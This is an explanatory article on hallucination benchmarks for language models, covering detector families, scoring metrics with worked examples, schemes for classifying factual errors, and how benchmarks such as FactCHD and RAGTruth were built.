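# Hallucination benchmarks for language models: choosing the types of factual error to test, and ranking detectors

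## What a hallucination benchmark measures

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as fact, and researchers call these statements hallucinations. A hallucination benchmark is a set of model answers, each labeled true or false. Researchers mainly use it to test detectors, programs that flag false answers. For example, a user asks ChatGPT "Who was the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal?" and ChatGPT replies that she was Queen Urraca of Castile. His mother was Dulce of Barcelona, so a good detector should flag the answer.

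Chen, Song and colleagues (2023) tried this question and answer on two detectors in *FactCHD*, the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name. In their set-up, a detector receives the question and answer, with no evidence and no hint about which words to check, and returns a label, factual or non-factual, with an explanation. The first detector was a version of Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, that the researchers had trained further on labelled examples. It had no access to search. It returned "factual", and its explanation only repeated the claim that Urraca was the mother as evidence. The second was GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with a search engine. It found a passage naming Queen Dulcia of Barcelona and returned "non-factual".

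The detector with search did better on this example, but on FactCHD's own test set of 6,960 question-answer pairs, the Llama detector scored 74.73 out of 100 and GPT-3.5 with search scored 68.63. These models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date, and one example is much weaker evidence than 6,960. Still, anyone choosing a detector from a benchmark table has to ask whether the ranking would hold on the answers they care about, and that depends on how the benchmark was built.

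### What counts as a hallucination

Chen and colleagues took their central term, fact-conflicting hallucination, from an early version of a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean*. The survey sorts hallucinations by what they conflict with. In one example, a user asks for a summary of a note about playing basketball with a friend called Hill, and the model conflicts with the user's input by calling the friend Lucas. In another, the model writes about Adam Silver, the commissioner of the NBA, then conflicts with its own text a few sentences later by calling him Stern, the name of a former commissioner. The answer about Afonso's mother is fact-conflicting because it contradicts established facts about the world, rather than the user's input or the model's earlier text.

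Zhang and colleagues extend the term further, to anything nobody can verify. They want a clear rule, and they concede that this one also covers harmless things such as a model's idea for a research paper. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, separate contradiction from fabrication. They illustrate contradiction with a model that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone, and fabrication with a model that reports that the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence. A labeller can disprove the first claim by looking up Alexander Graham Bell, but can only search for the tiger and find nothing, which is a weaker kind of disproof. Reserving "fact-conflicting" for contradictions avoids this problem but leaves some fabrications without an obvious label.

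A second distinction, between factual correctness and faithfulness, causes more confusion in practice. An answer is factually correct if it agrees with the world. It is faithful if a supplied text or reference answer supports it, whether or not that text is true. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks shape detector scores, notes that an answer can have either property without the other. If a user pastes in a genealogy website that wrongly lists Urraca as Afonso's mother, and the model repeats it, the answer is faithful but false. If the pasted text says only that Afonso was the third king of Portugal, and the model adds that his mother was Dulce of Barcelona, the answer is true but unfaithful, because nothing in the text supports it. A detector that compares answers with the text would get both cases wrong if the labels were for factual correctness.

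In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose reserving the word "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with its input. By this definition, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. They separate the two problems because they need different fixes. Teaching a model to decline when unsure, for example, reduces hallucination in their sense but adds no knowledge. The distinction seems right for people who train models, but it helps much less with testing detectors. Few people outside a lab can inspect the training data (Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in), and a reader who wants to know who Afonso's mother was doesn't care where the wrong name came from.

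### Scoring models and scoring detectors

Huang and colleagues divide hallucination benchmarks into those that measure how much models hallucinate and those that measure how well detectors catch hallucinations. In the first kind, each model writes its own answers to questions that are either fixed or generated by a fixed procedure. For example, one task in HalluLens generates 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages and records how often a model refuses, how often it is wrong when it answers, and how often it is right overall. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, refused 4% of the questions and got 45% of the rest wrong. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B refused 57% and got 27% of the rest wrong. The Llama model hallucinated less by this measure, but it answered only 32% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

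In a detector benchmark, the answers are fixed too and come with labels, and only the program that reads them varies. A benchmark's name doesn't reliably show whether it tests detectors or models. HaluEval, a 2023 collection of 35,000 items, is a detector benchmark despite the "Eval", while its successor, HaluEval 2.0, scores the answers that models write to 8,770 questions.

Benchmarks that measure how often models hallucinate often depend on benchmarks that test detectors. When models answer in free text, a judge has to decide which answers are false, and Huang and colleagues note that the judge is usually a human or another model. A model used this way is a detector, and its mistakes directly affect the hallucination rates that the benchmark reports.

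Detectors differ mostly in where they look for signs of error. The main families are these:

- An LLM judge is a language model with a prompt telling it to decide whether an answer is correct.
- Claim checkers split an answer into separate claims, retrieve evidence for each one and compare the two.
- Sampling methods put the same question to the original model many times and treat disagreement among the replies as a sign of error.
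- Token-probability methods look at how likely the model made each word, or piece of a word, as it wrote the answer, and treat low values (on "Urraca", say) as a warning.
- Activation classifiers, or probes, are small programs that researchers train on labelled answers to separate true from false using the numbers inside a model as it processes text.

Only the claim checkers always use a source outside a model, and their accuracy is limited by what the search returns. An LLM judge without search relies on what it learned in training. Sampling and token probabilities measure the original model's uncertainty, which is only a proxy for truth. A model that has firmly learned the wrong mother for Afonso may name her with high probability in all ten of ten replies, and neither method would detect the error.

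The families also need different things from a benchmark. A judge or a claim checker can work from text alone. Token probabilities generally have to come from the model that wrote the answer, so a benchmark can't test methods that use them if it stores only text and nobody can run the model any more. Some activation classifiers can still be tested by having a separate open model read the text. Belikova and Rykov warn that this replaces the original signal with a different one, and they want researchers to disclose it.

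### The usual scores, on 100 answers

Suppose a detector reads 100 answers, of which 20 are hallucinated, and gives each a high, middle or low suspicion score.

| Detector's score | Hallucinated | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Middle | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Low | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of answers that are hallucinated, here 20/100 = 0.20.

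To get yes-or-no verdicts, someone has to choose a threshold. Say the detector flags only the high scores. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated: 15/25 = 0.60. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags: 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} = \frac{0.90}{1.35} \approx 0.67$$

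The harmonic mean is close to the lower of its two inputs when they are far apart, so a detector can't make up for very low precision with perfect recall. Plain accuracy is less informative here because the detector gets 15 + 70 = 85 answers right, while a program that never flags anything would get 80.

F1 depends on which class counts as positive. The calculation above uses "hallucinated" as the positive class, as Chen and colleagues did for FactCHD. With "correct" as the positive class, the same verdicts give a precision of 70/75, a recall of 70/80 and an F1 of 0.90. F1 also depends on the threshold. If the detector also flags the middle scores, recall rises to 19/20 = 0.95, precision drops to 19/49 = 0.39, and F1 falls to 0.55.

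AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random correct one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The table has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. The hallucinated answer scores higher in 15 × 70 + 4 × 50 = 1,250 pairs, and the two tie in 15 × 10 + 4 × 20 + 1 × 50 = 280. AUROC is therefore (1,250 + 280/2)/1,600 ≈ 0.87.

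Prevalence affects precision and F1, but not recall or AUROC. If we add 60 hallucinated answers with the same distribution of detector scores as the first 20, the set has 80 answers of each kind. The detector now flags 60 hallucinated answers and the same 10 correct ones. Recall stays at 0.75 and AUROC at 0.87, but precision rises to 60/70 = 0.86 and F1 to 0.80. On this balanced set, a program that flags every answer has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, the same F1 as the detector had on the original 100 answers. An F1 score therefore means little without the prevalence.

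Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers beyond what chance would give. Read the table as the work of two people, where the first called the 25 answers in the top row hallucinated and the second called the 20 in the left column hallucinated. They agree on 15 + 70 = 85 answers, or 0.85. Two people who labelled at random, at those same rates, would agree on 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65 of them. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the labellers achieved:

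$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} \approx 0.57$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Agreement of 85% sounds better than a kappa of 0.57 because most of the answers are correct, and two careless labellers would agree on those anyway.

### A score belongs to a detector and a benchmark together

Factors other than prevalence can also change a score while the detector stays the same. Belikova and Rykov classify these factors along three axes.

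The first axis is provenance, meaning where the errors come from. Some benchmarks collect natural hallucinations, the false statements a model made while trying to answer correctly. Some make errors more likely without writing them, for instance by withholding a text the model needs. Others create the errors deliberately. FactCHD does this by instructing ChatGPT to write a non-factual answer, so its false answers are prompted hallucinations.

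The second axis, typology, is which kinds of error the labels distinguish. Many benchmarks have just two labels. Others separate, for example, a wrong name from a wrong relation between two correct names. The third axis, granularity, is the unit that gets a label. If a ten-sentence biography of Afonso II has one mistake, his mother's name, one benchmark may mark the whole text as hallucinated, another may mark one claim in ten, and a third only the words "Queen Urraca of Castile". The unit matters even among benchmarks that mark stretches of text. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the labels cover characters, words, names or sentences.

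On these axes, FactCHD uses prompted errors and labels each whole answer as factual or non-factual. It also sorts items by the operation on facts needed to check them (looking up one fact, chaining several, comparing facts or combining sets). This well-known sorting affects which items the benchmark contains, but it is not a typology in this sense because it doesn't add to the two labels.

Belikova and Rykov write the score of a detector $d$ on a benchmark $B$ as

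$$S(d;B) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,E,\ell) \sim D_B}\left[\mu_B(\hat{\ell},\ell)\right], \qquad \hat{\ell} = \Pi_{B \leftarrow d}\big(d(x,y,E)\big)$$

Each item drawn from the benchmark's collection, $D_B$, consists of an input $x$ (the question about Afonso), an answer $y$ (Urraca), the evidence $E$ that counts for this benchmark, and the benchmark's label $\ell$ (non-factual). The evidence may be a supplied text, retrieved documents or knowledge of the world at a given date. The date matters because facts change, and "Stern" was once the right answer to a question about the NBA's commissioner. The detector's output for an item may not have the form the benchmark needs, so a conversion step, $\Pi_{B \leftarrow d}$, turns it into a predicted label $\hat{\ell}$. The metric $\mu_B$ compares this with the benchmark's label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all items.

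The conversion step is easy to overlook, but it can change a detector's score. In the table of 100 answers, this step was the choice of threshold, and changing the threshold alone lowered F1 from 0.67 to 0.55. Some conversions are also impossible. Marks on individual false claims can be converted into a verdict on the whole answer by flagging any answer that contains one, but the reverse doesn't work because a verdict on the whole answer doesn't identify which claim is false.

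The formula fits accuracy exactly, because accuracy is an average over single items. F1, AUROC and kappa depend on the whole table at once, so for them the average is only a loose description. This matters little for the main idea, which is that almost every term has the subscript $B$, and that two scores from different benchmarks are comparable only if the items, labels, units, conversions and metrics are similar enough. Belikova and Rykov directly test the effect of the metric on marked stretches of text, but for the effects of provenance and typology they rely on argument and their reading of existing benchmarks.

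The formula also doesn't determine whether changing the benchmark changes the ranking of detectors or only their scores. A harder benchmark that took ten points off every detector would leave the ranking the same, but one that took thirty points off the methods that rely on sampling and none off the claim checkers could reverse it. The only way to find out is to run the same detectors on more than one benchmark.

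## Choosing which types of factual error to test

Benchmark builders choose which factual errors to test. They have mostly sorted these errors by the operation on facts needed to check an item, by the form of the error, or by the relation between the statement and the evidence.

The false sentence "Afonso II's mother was Urraca of Castile" can be classified by operation, form and relation to evidence. It is a single-fact item by operation, because one fact (his mother was Dulce) settles it. Its form is a wrong entity, because replacing Urraca with Dulce makes it true. It could also count as a wrong relation, because Urraca was his wife, so changing "mother" to "wife" would make it true too. Its relation to evidence depends on the passage. It contradicts a passage that names Dulce as his mother, but a passage that only lists him as the third king of Portugal neither supports nor contradicts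 it.

Small changes to the sentence change its error type under one scheme but not another. The evidence in this table is a passage saying that Afonso II was the third king of Portugal and the son of Dulce.

| Sentence | Operation | Form | Relation to the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afonso II's mother was Urraca of Castile. | Single fact | Wrong entity or relation | Contradicted |
| The mother of Portugal's third king was Urraca of Castile. | Multi-hop | Wrong entity or relation | Contradicted |
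| Afonso II's mother was fond of chess. | Single fact | Unverifiable detail | Unsupported |

A benchmark can therefore have equal numbers of single-fact and multi-hop items and still contain nothing but wrong names.

Grouping test items by operation also lets a builder report precision and F1 for each group, such as multi-hop items, because true answers have an operation too. With groups based on the form of error, such as wrong entity or wrong relation, the builder can report only recall if the detector just returns "factual" or "non-factual", because its false alarms are on true answers, which have no form of error.

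### By the operation needed to check an item

This way of sorting grew out of research on fact-checking, where the test items were claims rather than chatbot answers. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built *FEVER*, a set of 185,445 claims for testing programs that check statements against Wikipedia. They showed annotators a sentence from Wikipedia and asked for claims containing a single piece of information. The annotators also altered the claims, for example by negating them or swapping one entity for another. In a separate round, annotators marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

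Even this set doesn't test only single facts, since about 17% of the claims need evidence from more than one sentence. For example, to check the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, a program has to find out where the riots happened and which county has the most people.

Over 87% of FEVER's claims need only one Wikipedia article, so Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) built *HoVer*, a set of 26,000 claims that each need two to four. They lengthened claims by replacing a name with a description from another article. For example, the racing driver Patrick Carpentier became the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season. This made the evidence much harder to find. A simple word-matching search that returned 100 articles per claim found all the necessary ones for 80% of claims that need two articles, 39% of those that need three and 15% of those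 that need four.

The best argument for sorting by operation is that it can show where a detector's search or reasoning fails. The weakness is that the label describes the steps the benchmark's builder intended, and a detector may need fewer. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which programs designed for single-hop questions did well on multi-hop ones. In their own test, a model given no evidence still classified 63.7% of the claims correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing.

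Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *FactKG*, took their types from the shapes that facts form in a knowledge graph, a store of facts written as subject, relation, object. They used DBpedia, a graph drawn from Wikipedia, and produced 108,674 claims of five types. Their examples concern a cruise ship, the AIDAstella, and its builder, Meyer Werft:

- One-hop: Meyer Werft built the ship.
- Conjunction: AIDA Cruises operated the ship, and Meyer Werft built it.
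- Existence: Meyer Werft had a parent company.
- Multi-hop: a company in Papenburg built the ship (the claim leaves out the company's name).
- Negation: Meyer Werft in Papenburg did not build the ship.

The listed types overlap. Kim and colleagues made negated versions of claims from the other four types, so a negated multi-hop claim counts only as negation.

They compared BERT, a small language model they trained on the claims alone, with a system that fetched facts from the graph. On one-hop claims the graph-based system was far more accurate, at 83.2% against BERT's 69.6%. On multi-hop claims it was slightly less accurate, at 68.8% against 70.1%, perhaps because it more often fetched the wrong facts when the claim left an entity unnamed. Which system ranks higher therefore depends on the type of claim, but in a benchmark made of just these two types, BERT would have the higher overall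 accuracy only if more than about 92% of the items were multi-hop.

Researchers were still using these sets in 2025. *ClaimPKG* (2025) presents a system for checking claims against a knowledge graph and tests it with data from FactKG, HoVer and FEVEROUS. The evidence for FEVEROUS claims can include tables.

*Towards Understanding Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Pinocchio, a benchmark that turns claims from existing fact-checking sets into 20,713 questions in seven groups. The groups cover claims that need several facts, claims that need tables, adversarial wording, facts that change over time, claims from the internet, specialist subjects and languages other than English. Only some of these groups describe operations on facts; others describe a claim's source, subject or language. The benchmark tests models' factual knowledge, not how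 well detectors work.

Still, it gives a useful check on whether more hops make a question harder. On questions from FEVER, the macro F1 of GPT-3.5 (its F1 averaged over the possible answers) fell from 51.3 with one hop to 47.0 with three. Hu and colleagues also sorted the questions from FEVEROUS by their main difficulty, and GPT-3.5 scored 33.4 on multi-hop reasoning and 27.9 on numerical reasoning. Neither FactKG nor FactCHD has a separate type for numerical reasoning.

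FactCHD's items follow four patterns: single-fact (labelled "vanilla"), multi-hop, comparison and set-operation. A comparison item might ask whether the Alps or the Pyrenees are higher. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks covered mostly single facts, which is why they chose these four. They classify eight of the nine earlier sets they compare as vanilla and only HoVer as multi-hop.

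This overstates the gap. FEVER has thousands of claims that need several sentences of evidence. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) review 23 hallucination benchmarks and introduce a new one. They point out that the question-answering part of HaluEval comes from a multi-hop set. The comparison also leaves out FactKG, which appeared a few months before FactCHD. But FactKG has no type for comparisons or set operations, so part of the gap was real.

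A more serious limitation is that Chen and colleagues chose the four patterns in advance rather than deriving them from a count of real errors. They wrote questions to fit the patterns, had several open models answer them, then labelled the answers and used them as examples of what ChatGPT should produce. The test set has 4,451 single-fact (64%), 1,013 multi-hop, 706 comparison and 790 set-operation items. These shares result from how the set was built and do not measure how often models in use make each kind of mistake.

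One can defend this as a stress test, because someone who often asks which countries belong to both of two alliances needs a detector that can handle sets, even if such questions are rare elsewhere. I think this defence justifies the separate score for each pattern, but not the overall score, which averages over the patterns in proportions that nobody has matched to any real use.

In FactCHD, the source of the facts also varies with the pattern. Single-fact items come from texts, including FEVER and collections of claims about health and climate. Items for the other patterns come from two knowledge graphs, Wikidata and the biomedical PrimeKG. If a detector does worse on multi-hop items, the cause may be the extra hop or the different subject matter.

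### By the form of the error

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sorted errors in machine-written news summaries by which part of the sentence was wrong. They drew on frame semantics, a linguistic theory that describes an event as a predicate ("approve") with participants and circumstances. Suppose an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary has a wrong relation if it replaces "approved" with "rejected", a wrong entity if it names a COVID-19 vaccine, and a wrong circumstance if it gives the year as 2014. Four other error types are pronouns that refer to the wrong thing, false links between statements, information absent from the article, and grammar too broken to interpret.

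Unlike Chen and colleagues, they tested their list against real errors. Annotators sorted the mistakes in 2,250 summaries from existing systems and labeled only about 1% as "other". In summaries of about three sentences, the most common errors were wrong entities and wrong references. In one-sentence summaries, the most common were information absent from the article and wrong entities, and there were no errors in the links between sentences. The common forms depended on the task, so a count from one task is a poor guide to another. The labels also measure faithfulness to the article, not factual correctness.

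Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, adapted the idea to factual correctness. For their benchmark, FAVA-Bench, they put 200 prompts to ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, and students marked the errors. The six forms, with examples about the footballer Lionel Messi, are:

- a wrong entity, such as the wrong date of birth;
- a wrong relation, such as Messi acquiring the club PSG;
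- a wholly contradicted sentence, such as one denying that he ever captained Argentina;
- something invented, such as his "famous airplane kick";
- a subjective judgement, such as calling him the world's best player;
- an unverifiable detail, such as his singing to his family.

Sorting by form is most useful to people who want to correct errors as well as find them. Mishra and colleagues note that changing a phrase often fixes a wrong entity or relation, while an invented detail has to be removed. The forms also differ in frequency. Wrong entities made up 48.3% of all errors, but wrong relations were only 4.7% of ChatGPT's. In a benchmark with equal numbers of all six forms, wrong relations would be about three and a half times as common as they were among ChatGPT's errors.

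The answers in FAVA-Bench contain natural hallucinations, though Belikova and Rykov describe the errors as inserted on purpose. Mishra and colleagues did insert errors into the training data for their own detector.

The main problem with forms of error is that people disagree about them, as the two possible repairs to the sentence about Urraca suggest. In FRANK, three annotators agreed on whether a sentence was false with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.58, but kappa was only 0.39 for the form of error in sentences that all three called false. In FAVA-Bench, agreement fell from 75.1% on whether a sentence had an error to 60.3% on its exact form. Mishra and colleagues also left out errors of common sense, arithmetic and logic, which are hard to attribute to a particular phrase.

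Scores for each form of error can also exaggerate differences that don't matter to the user. In *FRED* (2025), a study of detectors for financial text that also used the FAVA data, a small model with extra training led on every form of error. Its F1 was 93.6 on invented content and 79.8 overall. OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model, reached 67.2 on wrong entities. But when the models only had to say whether an error was present, they scored close together, at 92.1 and 89.7. These last two scores are the relevant ones for someone who only wants to block false answers.

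### By the relation to evidence

A statement can contradict the evidence or go beyond it. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this distinction to label errors in nearly 18,000 answers that six models wrote from supplied texts. They divided the errors into conflicts and "baseless" additions, and each of these into evident and subtle. In one evident conflict, the passage gives weeks 24 to 30 as the best time for ultrasound pictures, but the model's answer gives weeks 20 to 32. Baseless additions were considerably more common than conflicts, so a benchmark with only contradictions would have missed most of the errors.

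This scheme suits a system that is supposed to stick to supplied documents, but it is less suited to testing factual correctness. If a model says that a restaurant takes credit cards and the supplied data don't mention cards, Niu and colleagues count a hallucination even if the restaurant does take them. They also tag additions that may be true, so other researchers can count them differently.

*ANAH* (2024) introduced a similar scheme that labels each sentence in an answer to a question as contradictory, unverifiable, free of hallucination or without factual content. In the labelling instructions of *ANAH-v2* (2024), "contradictory" means a clear conflict with the reference, and "unverifiable" means information that the reference neither mentions nor supports. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues use nearly the same division in their benchmark, TRIVIA+.

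Annotators have trouble distinguishing contradicted claims from unsupported ones. A sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer seems to refute the claim that she is Canadian, but Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose "not enough information" in this case, since people can have two citizenships. Jiang and colleagues wrote an exhaustive list of rules for such cases, but a second annotator's labels matched the originals only 63% of the time. When they merged "refuted" and "not enough information" into "not supported", the match rose to 90%.

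The label also depends on how much evidence the labeller has. A claim about Afonso's mother can change from unsupported to contradicted when someone finds one more page, even though the claim and the facts are the same.

Bang and colleagues use training data as the evidence, which lets them include questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up species. No page contradicts a description of the species, and the right response is to decline to describe it. GPT-4o failed to decline in 42% of cases, compared with 7% for Llama 3.1 405B.

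### Ten designs compared

The table covers ten of these designs. People or simple programs made the false claims in FEVER, HoVer and FactKG by altering true ones, so these false claims are neither natural nor prompted hallucinations.

| Benchmark | Types | Source of facts | Unit judged | Origin of false items | Who labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (2018), by Thorne and colleagues | Mostly single facts; three evidence labels | Wikipedia | Claim | Altered by people | People |
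| HoVer (2020), by Jiang and colleagues | Two to four hops | Wikipedia | Claim | Altered by people and programs | People |
| FRANK (2021), by Pagnoni and colleagues | Seven forms of error | The summarised article | Sentence | Natural | People |
| FactKG (2023), by Kim and colleagues | Five operations | DBpedia | Claim | Altered by programs | Set by construction; people checked a sample |
| FactCHD (2023), by Chen and colleagues | Four operations | Knowledge graphs and texts | Whole answer | Prompted | Set by the prompt; people filtered |
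| FAVA-Bench (2024), by Mishra and colleagues | Six forms of error | Web pages | Stretch of text | Natural | Students |
| RAGTruth (2024), by Niu and colleagues | Conflict or baseless, evident or subtle | Supplied text | Stretch of text | Natural | People |
| *ANAH* (2024) | Contradictory or unverifiable | Reference documents | Sentence | Natural | People, with a model's help |
| HalluLens (2025), by Bang and colleagues | Short answers, long answers, nonexistent things | Wikipedia; made-up names | Answer, or claims within a long one | Natural | No fixed labels; each run scores new answers |
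| TRIVIA+ (2026), by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues | Contradicted or not mentioned | Supplied text | Sentence | Natural | People, up to six per item |

In this group, the benchmarks that sort errors by operation all use manufactured errors, while those that sort by form or by evidence mostly use natural ones. This is partly practical, because a builder who wants a thousand set-operation items can generate them from a graph, whereas waiting for users to ask enough suitable questions would take a long time. Comparing FactCHD with RAGTruth therefore changes both the types of error and their origin.

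### A procedure for choosing

The choice of error types should start from the decision the scores will inform. Suppose a school wants to screen a history chatbot's answers before pupils see them, and has to choose between an LLM judge and a claim checker that uses search.

1. Write down what the detector will do and what counts as a failure. The school needs a verdict on each whole answer, and pupils supply no documents, so the labels should measure factual correctness. If the chatbot answered only from a set textbook, the relation to that textbook would be the natural scheme. The school also has to decide what to do with answers that nobody can verify.

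2. Collect real answers and find the false ones. For each false answer, write the correction and note the facts needed to check it. If 20% of answers are false, 300 answers give about 60 errors. A type that makes up 5% of errors then has a chance of $0.95^{60} \approx 0.05$ of not appearing at all, so a sample of this size will usually reveal the main types but can miss rarer ones.

3. Sort the errors under all three schemes, and build the benchmark around the one most likely to separate the options. The school is comparing a detector that searches with one that doesn't, and search can fail when an answer needs several facts, so it should probably sort by operation. If it wanted software to correct the answers, the form of the error would matter more. The other two labels are cheap to keep as tags, and they would reveal, for example, that all the multi-hop errors are wrong names.

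4. Have two people sort the same items separately, and merge types that they can't tell apart. More labels also make scores harder to read. When Hu and colleagues replaced three truth labels with six on the same kind of question, GPT-3.5's average F1 fell from 43.1 to 19.3. Part of such a drop is simple arithmetic, since a guess among six options is right half as often as a guess among three.

5. Decide how many items each type needs, separately from how much it should count. At the rate in ChatGPT's answers, finding 100 wrong relations would take about 2,100 natural errors, so the builder may have to seek out or manufacture the rare types. The overall score should then weight items by the shares found in step 2. Otherwise, a detector that is good at a rare type could win because the builder made so many examples of it.

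## Building multi-hop, comparison and set-operation items

A builder who needs more multi-hop, comparison or set-operation items than real answers supply can generate them from a knowledge graph. A query picks out the facts an item needs, and a template or a language model turns them into a question, a true answer and a false one. This takes little work, and each item comes with its label. The main risk is that errors or gaps in the graph can make labels wrong.

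### The four patterns as queries

If $r(a,b)$ stands for the fact that $a$ has relation $r$ to $b$, the patterns are:

- Single-fact: one fact, $r(a,b)$.
- Multi-hop: a chain, $r_1(a,y) \wedge r_2(y,b)$, where the question usually leaves out the linking entity $y$. Longer chains have more links.
- Comparison: an inequality between two values, $v(a) < v(b)$, such as two birth years.
- Set-operation: an intersection $A \cap B$, a union $A \cup B$ or a difference $A \setminus B$, where $A$ might be all the prizes that one person won.

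This small graph about the scientists Marie Curie and Linus Pauling is enough to build all four.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | born in | Warsaw |
| Marie Curie | birth year | 1867 |
| Marie Curie | won a Nobel Prize in | Physics (1903) |
| Marie Curie | won a Nobel Prize in | Chemistry (1911) |
| Linus Pauling | born in | Portland, Oregon |
| Linus Pauling | birth year | 1901 |
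| Linus Pauling | won a Nobel Prize in | Chemistry (1954) |
| Linus Pauling | won a Nobel Prize in | Peace (1962) |
| Warsaw | is in | Poland |
| Portland, Oregon | is in | United States |

A strict three-part fact cannot also include the year of a prize. Wikidata attaches such details to the fact as "qualifiers", and the years in brackets serve as qualifiers here.

In the next table, N(Curie) is the set of fields in which Curie won a Nobel Prize, and N(Pauling) is the same for Pauling.

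| Pattern | Query | Question | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-fact | born in(Curie, x) | Where was Curie born? | Warsaw | Paris |
| Multi-hop | born in(Curie, y) and is in(y, x) | Which country is Curie's birthplace in today? | Poland | France |
| Comparison | birth year(Curie) < birth year(Pauling) | Who was born first? | Curie | Pauling |
| Intersection | N(Curie) ∩ N(Pauling) | In which field did both win? | Chemistry | Physics |
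| Union | N(Curie) ∪ N(Pauling) | In which fields did at least one of them win? | Physics, Chemistry and Peace | Physics, Chemistry and Medicine |
| Difference | N(Pauling) ∖ N(Curie) | In which field did Pauling win but not Curie? | Peace | Chemistry |

Even these items need care. The multi-hop question includes the word "today" because Warsaw was under Russian rule in 1867. The facts in the chain are true at different times, so without "today" a labeller could reasonably argue for either Poland or Russia. For the union question, the answer "Physics and Peace" names two correct fields and leaves one out, so the builder has to decide in advance whether an incomplete list is false.

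A chain can also have several right answers. *Neural-Symbolic Entangled Framework for Complex Query Answering* (2022) defines a hop as an operation on a whole set of entities $S$:

$$S' = \{e' : r(e,e') \text{ for some } e \in S\}$$

If the first hop returns three entities, the second hop starts from all three. A chain that starts with "students of Marie Curie" could therefore have many answers. A hop to a birthplace doesn't add more, because each person has only one.

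### How Chen and colleagues built FactCHD

To build the multi-hop, comparison and set-operation items, Chen and colleagues chose 438 widely used relations from Wikidata and PrimeKG and used K-hop walks to extract small pieces of the two graphs. A walk starts at a random entity and moves to a neighbouring entity K times, following a relation each time. They used simple rules to limit the overlap between pieces.

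ChatGPT then wrote questions and answers from these facts. *Unveiling the Siren's Song* (2023), an earlier version of the FactCHD paper, includes the prompts, which contain an explanation of the pattern, examples, and an instruction to write one correct and one incorrect response. In the multi-hop example, the facts link the basketball player Yao Ming to his wife, his wife to her university, and the university to its founding in November 1952. The question is when the university was founded, and the incorrect response gives March 1954.

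The prompts suggest several ways to write an incorrect response, such as inventing information, misunderstanding the question, reasoning badly, or giving an answer that is "too general or too specific". The last is a poor instruction for a benchmark of fact-conflicting hallucinations, because a vague answer can be true. For example, "In the 1950s" is a less useful answer to the question about the university, but it doesn't contradict the correct answer.

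The comparison example has a different flaw. The question is whether the basketball player Chris Paul or Franklin Roosevelt was taller. The incorrect response names Paul as taller but correctly gives his height as 183 centimetres and Roosevelt's as 189. A detector could reject this answer for contradicting itself, without checking either height.

Chen and colleagues built the single-fact items differently, from supported and refuted claims in FEVER and similar collections. They used ChatGPT only to write a question that each claim would answer. For example, "Chris Terrio is an American" becomes the answer to a question about which country Terrio is from. The false single-fact answers are therefore existing claims, many of which people wrote by altering true ones. FactCHD's false answers are usually described as prompted hallucinations, but this is accurate only for the other three patterns.

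They also had ChatGPT judge these claims and used the results to select items. Their description of this step is hard to interpret, but if they kept the claims ChatGPT got wrong, the selection would have lowered GPT-3.5's score when they later tested it as a detector.

To refine the prompts, Chen and colleagues compared five sample outputs per pattern with their collection of realistic examples and decided by majority vote whether each was similar enough. They revised the prompts until consistency reached 95%. That figure covers style and form, not whether the labels are right. Also, with only five samples, a prompt that produced acceptable outputs 80% of the time would still have all five pass about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

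Next, they used Sentence-BERT, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, to remove 1,538 near-duplicate training items and 632 near-duplicate test items.

For each item, ChatGPT also wrote a "chain of evidence" that explains the label and serves as the reference for scoring detectors' explanations. The prompt gave ChatGPT the question, the answer, the facts and the correct label. Because ChatGPT had to justify that label, its explanation is not an independent check on it.

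Finally, 21 annotators in seven groups of three voted on whether each item fitted its pattern, had the right label and had a logical chain of evidence. They could use search engines. They removed 565 training items and 258 test items, which left these totals:

| Split | Single-fact | Multi-hop | Comparison | Set-operation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 31,986 | 8,209 | 5,691 | 5,497 | 51,383 |
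| Test | 4,451 | 1,013 | 706 | 790 | 6,960 |

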